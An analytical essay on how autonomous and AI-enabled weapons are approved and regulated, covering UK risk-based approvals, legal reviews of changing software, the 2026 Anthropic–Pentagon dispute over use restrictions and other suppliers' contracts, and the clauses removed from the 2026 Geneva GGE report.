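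The ordinary purchasing process is the main check on weapons exempt from senior review, such as a supervised gun that defends a base against drones. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports on a November memo meant to reform the lengthy approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons. Faster approval could save soldiers from drone attacks, but exempt weapons would have no senior review to catch problems the shorter process misses.

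### Britain's approvals by level of risk

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), the public part of JSP 936, bases the choice of who must approve a system on its ethical risk rather than its degree of autonomy. It covers weapons as well as software that recognises objects or proposes courses of action. A British program that recommends targets would therefore need an approval that the American directive does not require.

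The project team assesses the ethical risk at the start and again after any material change. It combines the likelihood and impact of harm into a rating, which determines who must approve:

| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The ministry's second permanent secretary, a top civil servant, or exceptionally ministers |
| Major | A ministry-wide body, such as the Investment Approvals Committee |
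| Moderate or minor | The organisation running the project, such as one of the armed services, which may delegate |

AI that contributes to physical attacks gets "special attention". If the risk warrants it, the team must refer the project to the ministry's Defence AI and Autonomy Unit.

The rating uses residual risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. This makes sense because a munition with a ten-minute timer is less dangerous than one without. But it also lets an optimistic team lower the level of approval it needs. If the munition's team assumes that planners will always find civilian radars before launch, it may rate the risk as moderate and keep the decision inside its own service. The airfield case shows how that assumption could fail.

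Each major part of the ministry has now appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO), according to UK Defence Journal. The RAISO must ensure that projects have proper assurance and that someone manages the risk when military needs conflict with ethical principles. When a system moves from developers to users, the receiving organisation's RAISO must understand and accept the system's risk. Each organisation's board must send the second permanent secretary a statement of ethical assurance every year, backed by auditable evidence. If a system in use behaves outside acceptable bounds, the organisation must withdraw it until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

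The rulebook lets teams that can't meet a requirement adapt it after assessing the added risk, and the cover note describes the document as "the aiming point or ideal end state". The ministry declines to list forbidden systems because it thinks compliance depends on how a system works rather than what it does. It thinks a given concept is much more likely to be one that a team could eventually build responsibly than one that is unacceptable in itself.

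Suppliers don't have to appoint a RAISO, according to the law firm Burges Salmon, although many have someone in a similar role. Outside advice comes mainly from an ethics panel with members from universities, industry and civil society as well as defence. The panel has no power to stop a project. It had met ten times when the ministry published *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), its report on the RAISOs' work.

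### Legal reviews of software that keeps changing

A weapons review covers different questions from an ethical risk assessment. The lawyer checks whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether users can direct it at military objectives and limit its effects as the law requires. For the radar-hunting munition, the last question is the difficult one. The answer depends on test results, and often on conditions such as "only where there are no civilian radars".

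Australia, which is outside NATO, described its weapon review procedure in papers to the Geneva group in 2018 and 2019. Military lawyers review a weapon, drawing on technical advice about how it is expected to be used. Australia treats the review as one of a series of controls that also includes testing, training, the rules for a particular operation and evaluation afterwards. A reviewer can therefore approve a weapon on the condition that later controls keep it out of places it isn't suited to. The approach works only if those conditions reach the planners, and outsiders can't check this because the individual reviews are not public.

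Researchers have usually counted roughly 20 states with a known procedure for such reviews, although Additional Protocol I has more than 170 parties. The true number could be higher because some states may review weapons in secret. Many others buy foreign weapons and may rely on the seller's assurances. That is risky for software trained on data, because a munition tested against radars in the seller's region may never have been tested against those in the buyer's region.

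Software also changes after legal reviewers approve it. If engineers update the munition every two weeks and a full review takes two months, there will be four newer versions by the time the lawyers finish. Reviewing only "substantial" changes saves work, but small changes add up. Ten updates that each raise the error rate on civilian emitters by a tenth would take it from 5% to 13%. The American directive guards against this, at least on paper, because it compares a modified weapon with the one officials approved rather than with the previous version.

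Lawyers could instead approve a range of changes in advance. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration already does something similar for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer describes the changes it plans and how it will test them, and it needs no new application if it keeps to the approved plan. A weapons reviewer could allow retraining as long as the target list and area of use stay the same and the new version does no worse on a hidden test set. Adding ship radars to the target list would trigger a new review. This method makes frequent repairs practical, but the lawyer's conclusion depends even more on the quality of the tests.

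### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Contracts can impose requirements that a government has not written into its own rules. They can also prevent a supplier from imposing any. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over two such restrictions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that draws on the appeal court's opinion, gives most of the sequence:

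- **Before the dispute:** Anthropic loosened its terms for national security customers but kept bans on using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".
- **January:** Hegseth issued the "any lawful use" order for AI contracts.
- **24 February:** Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 27 February to accept.
- **26 February:** Anthropic refused. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products.
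- **3 March:** Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented "a significant supply chain risk".
- **6 March:** The department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, which meant by 2 September.
- **26 March:** In a separate case, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the president's order and a parallel designation under another law. The judge found that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public statements.
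- **8 April:** The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered Anthropic's challenge.
- **25 September:** The court ruled for the department by two votes to one.

A majority of the appeals court held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a national security risk under a 2018 procurement law. The decision leaves the Pentagon free to keep Claude out of its systems, including those that contractors run for it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that Anthropic was weighing its options after the ruling. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* suggest that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

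Anthropic didn't object to military use in general, and neither ban covered recommendations to a human officer, such as Maven's. Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons and that using them this way would endanger soldiers and civilians, though he said such weapons might later prove necessary. On surveillance, the company argued that AI could assemble scattered, legally obtained data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that the law did not yet account for this.

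The Pentagon replied that Congress, the courts and its own policies already set the limits, and that a private company should not have a veto over military operations. It denied any interest in mass surveillance of Americans. It also feared that a supplier who disagreed with an operation might interfere with software that troops relied on. Anthropic told the courts that it could not switch off or alter a model already running on the department's classified systems.

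The Pentagon has a good point about democratic control. Voters can replace a government but not a supplier's chief executive, and a company could one day use the same power to block an operation that most people would support. The Pentagon's argument that existing rules are enough is weaker. No American law specifically bans autonomous weapons, so for them "any lawful use" leaves the limits largely to IHL and a directive that the department can rewrite or waive. The exclusion also goes further than democratic control requires, since a customer who dislikes a contract's terms can normally buy elsewhere without labelling the seller a security risk.

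### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified systems within hours of the 27 February deadline. According to the part of the contract it published, the department may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Since Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each attack, this clause adds little to the directive.

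OpenAI's technical terms may restrict more. The company said its models would run only in the cloud, with its own safety software and security-cleared staff involved, so a munition without a radio link couldn't use them. A few days later, OpenAI added an explicit ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted the lawful-use standard. Google reportedly did the same for classified work in April, with wording that discouraged both disputed uses but gave Google no veto. In May the Pentagon announced agreements for "lawful operational use" with suppliers including Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. With so many alternative suppliers, one company's refusal can delay a use of AI but probably can't prevent it.

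The June presidential memorandum then turned the government's position into a general rule. Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, including subcontractors. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year, for example for testing or urgent operations, and must report each one to two presidential advisers. Observers largely regard the termination rule as a response to the Anthropic dispute. Nguyen and Horowitz assess the memorandum in a piece for the Council on Foreign Relations.

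Even a restriction that both sides accept is hard to enforce, because a supplier can't detect a violation inside a classified network unless the contract gives it access to logs or cleared staff. A useful contract would specify who can see the records and what happens after a violation. Governments can also use contracts to demand test data and incident reports from suppliers. These terms would improve safety more than a general promise of responsible use, but the public can rarely read them.

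The EU AI Act excludes AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company operates them. The EU's treaties leave national security to its member states. If a company adapts a military image-recognition program for a civilian police force, the Act can apply to that use, but it doesn't require anyone to inspect the version used in a weapon.

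### Secrecy and outside inspection

Under the procedures described here, the United States, Britain and Australia can field an AI weapon without approval from anyone outside government. Most outside checking happens later and depends on what the ministry reports. Congress receives waiver notices and, under a 2024 law, yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. British ministers answer to Parliament. In the Anthropic case, judges considered whether the department could exclude a supplier, not whether any weapon was safe to use. The June memorandum created no outside regulator. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), a statement from a privacy group, says the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

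The reasons for secrecy are serious. An approval file would put the munition's settings and worst test results in one place, and every additional reader increases the chance of a leak. Engineers may also record fewer doubts if they expect outsiders to read them. A slow inspection could leave soldiers without a weapon they need.

Secret weapons still need inspection, but the inspectors should be chosen carefully. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent American agency, has overseen safety at nuclear weapons sites for decades. Its staff hold security clearances, and it publishes recommendations that the energy secretary must answer but may reject. In Britain, judicial commissioners must approve the most intrusive surveillance warrants after ministers have signed them. A similar body for autonomous weapons could read the full file and publish only how many systems officials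 had approved, refused or waived, figures that would not help anyone build a decoy.

Foreign inspection would be much harder. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can cover sensitive equipment while inspectors check the rest of a site. This works poorly for software, because two identical munitions can run different programs and a crew can load another version after the inspectors leave. A state could deposit a digest of the approved software with a neutral body. Investigators could then check a recovered munition against the digest, provided they recovered enough of the munition to read its memory.

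## What states agreed and removed in the Geneva text of 2026

A neutral inspector would need an agreed standard to inspect against. The GGE's final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, is the closest that states have come to such a standard for autonomous weapons. The group adopted it by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Because any party could have blocked the report, the clauses that states removed show where their agreement ended.

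The chair, Robert in den Bosch, led the group through several drafts. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs lists rolling texts of 18 December 2025 and 5 June 2026, a draft report of 7 July and a revision of 3 September. On the evening of 4 September, the chair suspended the formal meeting, had the group "stop the clock" and asked the parties to reconvene in another room to finish.

Two published accounts describe what was removed from the text. Hankyoreh 21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), a Korean news magazine article, compares the June draft with the final version. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) gives a shorter list of deletions and blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. Both report that the words "predictability", "reliability", "traceability" and "explainability" were removed.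 Most of the other deletions appear in only one account, so the evidence for them is weaker.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | June draft to 3 September 2026 | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | June: "human judgement and control"; 3 September: no "human" before "control" | "Control and human judgment", in the chair's summary |
| Effects nobody can foresee | Use banned if effects cannot be "anticipated and limited" as IHL requires | In the June draft | Deleted, according to Hankyoreh 21 |
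| Making, buying and transferring unlawful systems | States "shall refrain" | Chair removed it on 3 September | Deleted |
| Target types, time and area | Limits on all three, and use only against "military objects" | Restriction on targets gone by July | No reported deletion of the limits on time and area |
| Number of attacks | One of the listed limits | In the June draft | Deleted, according to Hankyoreh 21 |
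| Mission parameters | No significant change by the system without human intervention | Still there on 4 September, before the last session | Deleted, according to Hankyoreh 21 |
| Deactivation | Timely deactivation, self-destruction or similar | No reported change | No reported deletion |
| Legal review | New and modified systems | Both kinds | Reviews kept; clause on modified systems deleted, according to Hankyoreh 21 |
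| Testing | Includes "realistic simulations" | Dispute over "realistic" and "variable" | No reported deletion |
| Predictable, reliable, traceable, explainable | None of the four | All four in June; "explainable" gone on 3 September | None of the four |
| Bias | Measures against biased data and automation bias | Kept | No reported deletion |
| Interfaces and training | "Understandable human-machine interfaces", guidance and training | No reported change | No reported deletion |
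| Investigation of incidents | "Effective internal mechanisms" | Shortened on 3 September | No reported deletion |

### Which weapons the text covers

The group agreed on a definition after more than a decade of argument. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari's post on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, quotes it. The definition covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with deadly results and without an operator intervening.

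According to the United Nations transcript, the chair read out the group's understanding of these words before the text was adopted without a vote. Under that understanding, the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The group had considered definitions based on purpose or primary function but had not adopted them. A manufacturer therefore can't exclude a weapon from the definition by calling it a surveillance drone.

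The chair also explained the phrase "specific group of targets", which causes problems in the American directive too. It means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a category and the system decides which objects in it to attack, the definition covers the system. It therefore covers the radar-hunting munition when the crew gives it a list of radar types and a box on a map.

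Sari thinks the new wording leaves it unclear which components count as part of a weapon. Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, which excluded equipment that only helps a weapon, such as a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it and a third system may fire, and the combination can change from one attack to the next. If anything capable of contributing counts as part of the weapon, a state might have to conduct weapons reviews of ordinary sensors. The chair thought the old and new wording meant the same thing. Sari doubts it, and either way, a state could use the uncertainty to narrow its duties.

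### The order of three words

The June draft required "human judgement and control". The adopted version, as the chair summarised it, requires "control and human judgment". Delegations spent hours on the word order because "human" no longer clearly applies to "control" in the new version.

Hankyoreh 21 reports that Portugal and Pakistan were among the states that wanted the old word order. They were concerned that a state could read "control" on its own as something a machine does without human involvement. Pakistan treats control as the power to act on a legal judgement, so software could hold that power if only the judgement has to be human.

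The munition's map boundary and ten-minute timer control its flight, and an officer exercises judgement before launch. A government could argue that this plainly satisfies the new wording, "control and human judgement". Under the old wording, "human judgement and control", it would have to argue that limits people set in advance are a form of human control, which many delegations accept for some weapons. The munition might therefore pass under either wording. A weapon whose software sets its own limits is a harder case, because the new wording gives its owner an argument for compliance that the old one would not.

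Other passages reduced the risk. According to the United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the original order but accepted the new one because the text clarified that people exercise the control. A University of Nottingham researcher was less satisfied. In the debate on the 3 September draft, recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the researcher pointed out that the draft had also dropped "human" from one reference to a responsible chain of command and control but kept it in another. Translators into French, one of the convention's official languages, may have to settle what the English leaves open, because French can mark whether "human" describes one noun or both.

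The 3 September draft also added the words "as feasible" to the paragraph on how people exercise judgement and control, which caused nearly as much concern. Sri Lanka objected that this would turn a legal duty into an operational preference. An armed force could claim, for example, that a battle moved too fast for anyone to supervise the weapon, even though its own choice of weapon had created that speed. Stop Killer Robots feared that states would treat the measures that follow as optional. Neither published account of the deletions covers these words.

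### Limits on an attack

The December draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for states to limit an operation's types of targets, duration, area and the number of attacks the system could make by itself. Of these, only the limit on the number of attacks is reported as deleted. The deletion matters little for a munition that destroys itself in its first attack, but more for a drone with eight missiles or a gun stationed on a border for a month, because one decision by a commander could then cover any number of strikes.

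The restriction on targets had been removed earlier. The December text would have limited the weapons' targets to "military objects". In its August paper, the ICRC regretted that the July draft no longer limited them to military objectives by nature. The July draft also lacked the ban the ICRC wants on weapons that target people, and neither account of the adopted report mentions such a ban.

The most puzzling item on the list is the clause on mission parameters, which would have stopped a system from materially changing its targets or limits unless a person carried out or approved the change. For example, a munition with a ten-minute limit on its search for a radar could not have extended that limit on its own. Hankyoreh 21 reports that the clause is missing from the final text. Yet on 4 September Turkey's delegate cited it as paragraph 36(d) and stated for the record that the clause did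 not rule out autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within limits a person had already authorised.

The two accounts can both be true if the parties cut the clause in their last session, after Turkey spoke. The parties may instead have rewritten the clause so heavily that the magazine counted it as deleted. A late cut is possible but would be somewhat surprising, because Turkey said its statement rested on the paragraphs agreed "so far". Human Rights Watch does not list the clause among the removals, though its list is short.

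The paragraph numbering suggests that one paragraph earlier in the text was removed between the draft of 3 September and Turkey's statement a day later. The clause on mission parameters moved from 37(d) to 36(d), and legal reviews moved from paragraph 38 to 37. This fits the reported deletion of the ban on attacks with unforeseeable effects. It also suggests that the ban and the clause on mission parameters, if both are gone, were removed at different times.

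### The ban on effects nobody can anticipate

That ban had long been in the drafts. It prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" to the degree that IHL requires in that situation. Israel and the United States objected to the wording on 2 September, according to Hankyoreh 21. Israel wanted to keep only the word "limited", arguing that IHL requires a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm from the information available before an attack, but does not make foresight of a weapon's effects a condition of lawful use. The United States called the clause redundant because another one already required states to use these weapons lawfully.

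Austria's delegation said it could not understand the objections, since the clause had been in the text for years without any delegation challenging it and fully reflected existing law.

Israel's edit has some support in treaty language. Additional Protocol I, which Israel has not joined, prohibits attacks with means whose effects cannot be limited as the protocol requires, and that provision does not use the word "anticipated". Israel is also right that the law doesn't require perfect foresight. But a commander cannot weigh expected civilian harm without some ability to foresee it. According to the United Nations transcript, a speaker for Utrecht University and a partner institute argued this the same day, saying that the duties of precaution and proportionality both presume this ability.

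The two words also set different requirements. The radar-hunting munition's effects are limited because it can strike only once, inside a box of 100 square kilometres. But they are poorly anticipated if nobody has tested how its classifier responds to the weather radars in that box. Under the longer clause, an inspector could have argued that this gap alone made the launch unlawful. Without that wording, the inspector has to show a breach of distinction, proportionality or precautions, which depends much more on what a particular officer knew.

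The American point about redundancy is a limited argument for removing the clause, because keeping a clause that only restated the law would also have changed nothing. Israel's argument shows that the clause did not merely restate a rule everyone accepted. Governments that say existing IHL is enough disagree about what it requires of a weapon whose behaviour is hard to predict, which is the question they met in Geneva to discuss.

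### Four words that came and went

A 2024 version of the text required that the effects of autonomous weapons be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Russia proposed deleting the sentence because these were not legal categories, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 3*. The December 2025 draft omits all four words. Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, describes an online consultation in January at which the chair presented his changes to observers, including civil society groups. By June, all four words had been restored to the text.

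On 2 September Russia, India and Israel objected that terms such as explainability and traceability were unclear. Italy defended both as important safeguards, arguing that people responsible for a system need to understand how it reaches its results to spot possible bias and to assess and prevent the consequences. Spain called predictability, explainability and traceability cornerstones of compliance with IHL.

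Nottingham's representative answered the complaint about meaning the next day with a definition of each term:

- **Traceability** is recording, retaining and reconstructing a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour.
- **Reliability** is the probability that the system functions correctly and has the effects people anticipate.
- **Predictability** is being able to anticipate its outputs, behaviour and performance reliably under foreseeable conditions of use.
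- **Explainability** is understanding its inputs, outputs, behaviour and performance under those conditions.

Under these definitions, the objection does not hold for traceability, because an inspector can check whether a log exists and whether investigators can reconstruct a flight from it. Reliability can also be measured, although its definition includes no pass mark. "Understanding" is vaguer, because a test engineer and a lieutenant can both understand a munition in some sense without being able to explain why its classifier gave one signal a score of 0.91. The critics' objection was fair for explainability but much weaker for the other three terms, which engineers use every day.

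The harder question was how much of each quality to require. Turkey argued that absolute predictability is not a realistic standard for systems that learn. Pakistan agreed that absolute predictability was unattainable and said it was not asking for that, but that systems still had to be predictable. Australia, France and Singapore had already suggested a qualifier such as "adequately" or "sufficiently". This would have met Turkey's objection, but it would also have let each state decide what was adequate, much as the American policy does with "appropriate" human judgement.

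Britain's delegation objected to "traceable" for a different reason. It said the terms were all widely used technical terms with no distinct legal meaning. To engineers, "traceable" usually concerns reconstructing a system's data and decision logic, and has little to do with finding the person who must answer for an attack. Britain thought this was so close to explainability that the text could refer to explainability instead. The chair's next draft kept "traceable" and dropped "explainable", and Chile and Stop Killer Robots both protested. The report the group adopted left out the other three words as well.

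Utrecht's speaker had proposed removing the terms reliability, explainability, predictability and traceability while keeping their content. The draft already covered reliability in its clauses on testing and biased data, explainability in its requirement that people understand the weapon, and predictability in its ban on attacks with effects nobody could anticipate. It covered traceability least well, so the speaker suggested adding a sentence asking states to keep records, such as operational logs, that would let them review how a system had functioned.

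The plan was sensible, but it depended on the other clauses surviving. If the ban on unforeseeable effects were also removed, the text would lose its main provision on predictability. The chair did not mention records when he summarised the agreed elements to a preparatory meeting the following week. Moon Ah-young of the Korean peace group PEACEMOMO, who watched the session in Geneva, told Hankyoreh 21 that the basis for working out what had gone wrong after an accident was now weaker. The law on investigating war crimes still applies, but investigators may lack the logs they need because nobody was required to keep them.

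### Testing, bias and investigations

Delegations kept the duty to test with less dispute and argued mainly about the conditions for testing. The ICRC had praised the July draft for requiring tests in "realistic and variable operational environments". Australia wanted the chair to restore "realistic", while Britain wanted to require simulations only "when necessary", since other evidence might sometimes be enough. Utrecht's speaker warned that without the word "variable", a state could test in a narrow range of environments that did not match actual use.

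A small change of verb may have a larger effect. The December draft asked states to ensure that the capabilities and limitations of a weapon "are understood". On 3 September the chair changed "are" to "can be" because, according to the United Nations transcript, he thought an understanding was difficult to ensure. He was right that no state can guarantee what an officer understands. But in the airfield case, the test report mentioned the missing weather radar on page 60, and the planners could have understood the munition's limits if they had seen it. A state could meet the weaker wording without sending them the report.

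The December draft also asked for measures to prevent and mitigate biased data and automation bias "as much as possible". Ukraine wanted "must" instead of "should", arguing that reducing bias is part of the precautions IHL already requires. The draft did not specify how to measure success in reducing either kind of bias or in providing the "understandable" interfaces it asked of states. An operator with a clear interface could still approve every recommendation.

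The December version required states to have effective internal mechanisms for reporting and investigating incidents and acting on the results. The chair shortened this requirement to what he called the essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". States would still investigate their own incidents but have more freedom to choose how.

### Use, but not manufacture

The chair removed a clause in the December draft under which states would refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with IHL, except in small numbers for training and developing countermeasures. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken existing obligations. Ukraine had asked whether the clause was meant to work like the absolute bans on weapons of mass destruction.

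Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Chile, Cuba, Germany, New Zealand and the Philippines regretted the deletion, but most of them accepted the draft. Germany stated for the record that it still considered these issues an integral part of future negotiations.

Human Rights Watch reports that states also removed references to design and development. The adopted text therefore concentrates on how armed forces use the weapons. Legal reviews still cover development, but a state reviews its own weapons, and the text puts little pressure on a manufacturer that sells a badly tested munition abroad. Armenia and India had both asked for the text to address the diversion of weapons to unintended users.

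### What the agreed words commit anyone to

Turkey's statement shows most clearly how a cautious government reads the text. Turkey said the references to control and human judgement neither create a new standard nor require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. It takes "must" in the text to describe duties a state already has. Because it never joined Additional Protocol I, it would carry out legal reviews only to the extent of its own obligations. It also said that nothing in the report requires states to share source code or training data, a reading that would rule out the most useful kind of foreign inspection.

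Turkey also refused to accept the text as evidence of customary law, the rules that bind states without a treaty because states generally follow them as law. Ukraine, by contrast, had said two days earlier that it regarded weapons reviews as an emerging standard and that adopting the clause might help that standard develop, whatever instrument the clause ended up in. Neither state then blocked the report.

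The ICRC reads these provisions as a way to put existing law into practice, and it wants further rules. In August, before the cuts, it called the July draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a treaty and said states had to retain several elements, including the ban on unforeseeable effects, the four technical qualities and the level of detail in the measures for human control. If the reported deletions are right, states removed the first two and cut detail from the human control measures, so the ICRC's endorsement of the July draft doesn't necessarily extend to the adopted text.

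The final version also has a narrower legal scope than the December draft, which referred to international law in general and IHL in particular. Human Rights Watch says the final version covers only IHL, whereas the chair described it as covering "international law applicable in armed conflict", which could be slightly wider. Either description leaves out policing, where human rights law allows lethal force only as a last resort. The ICRC had warned that police might acquire autonomous weapons designed to attack people.

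The agreement still has some value, because Russia, China, the United States and Ukraine have all accepted one definition, a need for human judgement, legal reviews and the rule that machines can't take over responsibility. Norway called the 3 September draft a "razor-thin landing zone" but thought it gave helpful direction. However, the reported deletions include several of the provisions an inspector could have checked most easily: the number of attacks, changes to a weapon's limits, reviews after modification and the traceability that logs provide.

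### The Review Conference of November 2026

The report recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference endorse the agreed elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Human Rights Watch reports that by September, 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules, 70 of them parties to the convention. Those 70 are a majority of the CCW's 128 parties, but the CCW decides by consensus, so a majority cannot overrule the other parties.

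The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records the positions states took at the preparatory meeting a week after the GGE finished. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. It argued that another mandate only to deliberate would not resolve anything, and called for a mandate to negotiate a protocol. Russia repeated its opposition to new restrictions and wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. Britain and China supported a new mandate without saying that it had to lead to a treaty.

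The conference met from 16 to 21 November and gave the group two years to develop an instrument by consensus, so Russia could still block the result. The conference did not decide whether the instrument would be legally binding. Austria got a text to work on and a deadline, but no commitment to a treaty. ABC News reported the outcome as an agreement to work towards a possible accord by 2028.

An "instrument" could be a protocol, binding on the states that join it, or a non-binding declaration. Leaving this open made agreement possible in November, but it complicates the drafting. A government might accept a cap on the number of attacks in a declaration and reject the same words in a protocol, so delegates will have to bargain over clauses without knowing whether they will be binding. Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate one outside the CCW, as states did with the 2008 ban on cluster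 munitions. That produced a stronger text, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined it.
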